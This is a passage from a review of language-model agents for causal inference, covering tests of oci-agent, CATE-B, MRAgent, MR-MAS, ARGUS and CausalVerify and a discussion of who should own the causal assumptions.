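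Their most direct test kept the plan and the model fixed and varied what else Claude Sonnet 4.6 received, on ten of the datasets:

- the plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the file
- the plan and the full data, pasted into the prompt
- the ability to write and run Python
- Python and an instruction to use double machine learning, a modern method of adjusting for many confounders
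- the full oci-agent workflow

With only the plan and a sample of the data, the model gave answers that had no relation to the true effects. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten datasets and had the smallest errors and best intervals of the five versions. Comparing these two versions is unfair, because a model that can't run code can't open the data file. The comparison with the two versions that could write Python is more informative, though it rests on only ten datasets. All five versions also received the confounders in the plan, so the test measures estimation rather than identification.

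Scaffolding of this kind did worse than a prompt alone in one test of how effects differ between groups, where the full workflow had an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the model with only a prompt. The true differences were so small that guesses near zero were hard to beat. Chou and colleagues then built a test with larger differences, on which the full workflow did best.

### The disguised job-training data

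Simulated data are cleaner than real data, so Chou and colleagues also used a study of job training. An American programme had assigned people to training at random, and the training raised their 1978 earnings by $1,794 on average. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether methods without randomisation could recover the experimental result. Later researchers made this a standard exercise, in which they replace the experimental control group with people from one of two national surveys, the CPS or the PSID. Because the people in the surveys earned much more to begin with, a simple comparison suggests that training lowered earnings, by $8,498 with the CPS or $15,205 with the PSID.

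A language model may well have read the figure of $1,794. To check whether a model was reciting it, Chou and colleagues resampled the data, renamed the columns and raised or lowered the trainees' earnings by a fixed amount, which changed the true effect by up to twice its original size. A model that recited the answer would keep giving estimates near $1,794. When Claude had the full data in its prompt, its estimates moved by about $800 for every $1,000 change in the true effect and were almost never very close to $1,794.

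This is a better test than renaming the variables alone, because it changes the correct answer, so a memorised answer would be wrong. It shows that the model used the data, but not that it used them well. Across 20 resampled datasets for each survey, only the full workflow was reasonably accurate. Its median error was 19 percent with the CPS and 52 percent with the PSID, or about $340 and $930 on an effect of $1,794. When the model wrote its own code, its errors were often larger than the effect, whether or not it was told to use double machine learning.

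The critic withheld certification from the PSID estimate in 19 of the 20 datasets because the trainees had so little in common with the people in that survey. This was the right response, since the estimate had a 52 percent error. But the datasets were all resampled from the same famous study, whose confounders researchers had identified long ago. In a new study, someone would have to choose the confounders.

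### Systems that choose more for themselves

*Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot* (Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues, 2025) introduces CATE-B, a chatbot that tries to work out the adjustment set. A causal discovery algorithm draws the lines between variables. A language model then searches the scientific literature to decide which way the undirected lines point, and gives a confidence for each direction. CATE-B then looks for the adjustment set that depends least on uncertain arrows. If one valid set relies on an arrow with 60 percent confidence and another on an arrow with 90 percent, it picks the second.

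Berrevoets and colleagues tested it on simulated data about salt and blood pressure, where the true effect is 1.05. Five of the six discovery algorithms led to adjusting for age alone, and one common estimation method then gave about 0.97. The sixth, FCI, led to adjusting for urinary protein as well, and the same method gave −0.99. Urinary protein is a collider because salt intake and blood pressure both affect it. Over ten runs, the wrong estimate varied by only 0.006, slightly less than the right ones. The test shows that the result depends heavily on the adjustment set. It doesn't show whether the language model's arrows helped, because only the algorithm and the estimation method were varied.

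Other systems specialise in one research design, such as Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. Parents pass on their variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises cholesterol acts like random assignment to higher cholesterol, provided it affects disease only through cholesterol. In *MRAgent*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches the medical literature for possible causes of a disease and tests them with genetic data. They compared several language models in this role, using automated and human ratings, and worked through one complete case.

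Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, comparing MRAgent with a rival system, MR-MAS. In MR-MAS, six agents plan the study, fetch the genetic data, write and repair the code, interpret the results, and draft and review a paper. On ten pairs that experts considered implausible or not causal, such as height and type 2 diabetes, MRAgent reported three causal effects and MR-MAS reported none.

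But when Wei and colleagues gave MR-MAS the data that MRAgent had prepared for those three pairs, it found an effect in two of them. Much of its advantage over MRAgent therefore came from selecting and preparing the data differently. Finding no effect is also limited evidence that none exists. MR-MAS found no statistically significant effect of LDL cholesterol on stroke, a relationship that experts consider causal, and Wei and colleagues warn that some of their tests had little power.

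A complete run cost $0.53 to $7.55, depending on the model, and took 25 to 79 minutes. At that price, a laboratory could test a thousand pairs. If none were causal, about 50 would still pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and each would come with a draft paper.

### Auditing the assumptions

A program could also check whether a finished study gives good reasons for its assumptions. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built ARGUS to do this for difference-in-differences studies. It checks eleven points, including whether firms changed their behaviour before a policy began. If a government announces a carbon price two years early and factories start cutting emissions at once, a comparison of emissions before and after the starting date will understate the effect. For each point, ARGUS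 retrieves passages from the study, and a language model rates the risk as low, medium or high, or "unknown" if there are no relevant passages.

Zhang and colleagues planted one flaw at a time in a short invented study. ARGUS, running on GPT-4o, caught 8 of the 11 flaws, and a keyword search caught 2. But GPT-4o caught all 11 when it read the whole text and answered a separate question about each point. In the three cases ARGUS missed, the researchers had deleted the relevant evidence, and ARGUS answered "unknown".

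Real papers were much harder for ARGUS, and about 40 percent of its ratings on 26 economics papers were "unknown". Two people then rated five of the papers, for 55 ratings in all. ARGUS answered 33 of these, and its ratings were harsher than the human ones on 25 and more lenient on none. It often found a loosely related passage and treated the lack of evidence there as a serious flaw in the paper. On 19 of the 22 points where ARGUS answered "unknown", both raters found evidence in the paper.

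A correction rule raised the number of matching ratings from 8 to 25 of 33, but always answering "medium" would have matched 26. The researchers also derived the rule from the same five papers. None of the papers evaluated a climate policy, so the system has not been tested on its intended subject. For now, it can suggest passages for an expert to read, but its ratings are not reliable enough to rank studies.

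Running the analysis on data with a known answer is a stricter check. *CausalVerify*, by the same four researchers, includes both the paired experiment on research designs described earlier and a test in which models wrote code for 100 simulated studies. Of the 426 programs that ran without an error message, 15.5 percent still failed, even though any estimate within 50 percent of the reference counted as correct. With a limit of 10 percent, 27 percent failed. In an earlier trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so asking a second model to confirm a result is not a safe substitute for a known answer.

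A user with real data has no reference estimate, but could have the agent analyse simulated data with the same structure first. This would reveal coding errors and badly chosen methods, but not a wrong graph, because the user would build the simulation from that graph.

### Who should own the assumptions?

Defenders of full automation can point out that agents run the same checks every time, while busy people skip them. When Wei and colleagues repeated one analysis ten times with each of four models, the code differed but the estimates barely did. Experts' assumptions aren't always reliable. Sharma and colleagues found that many experts struggle to draw a causal graph and that some confuse correlation with causation. A model that has read the medical literature may know more about blood pressure than the person who uploaded the file. Someone who approves a hundred reports a month may stop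 reading them closely.

But repeating an analysis doesn't correct its assumptions, and in another Netflix example the right assumptions depended on how members behave. Chou and colleagues estimated how two activities affected whether members kept their subscriptions. Activity B had a clear effect when they analysed it alone, but the effect shrank and became uncertain when they also adjusted for activity A. They conclude that part of B's apparent effect probably reflects its correlation with A. That is right if A leads people to B, or if the same members tend to like both. But if B leads people to A, A is a mediator and the larger estimate is B's total effect. oci-agent can fit both models in minutes, but someone who knows how members come to each activity has to choose between them.

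Most developers of these systems want a person involved. *Beyond Correlation* (2025), a position paper on causal agents in biomedicine, calls for strict oversight because an agent's recommendations can affect experiments and patients. MR-MAS can run from start to finish without help, but Wei and colleagues still want experts to review its results before publication.

None of these studies measured whether human review catches wrong assumptions. Wei and colleagues did not test their system with non-specialist users, and in the oci-agent tests people had already written the plan. The case for review is therefore supported only by reasoning. It is strong for facts that only people close to the data know, such as how doctors chose their patients, and weak for routine steps such as checking balance between groups, which software does more consistently.

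Reviewers also need something short enough to check. CATE-B ends each session with a list of the assumptions it made and lets the user remove any that are wrong. For the drug trial, such a list would include the statement "Blood pressure affected who took the drug." Anyone who worked on the trial would know this was false, because a coin toss decided who took the drug.
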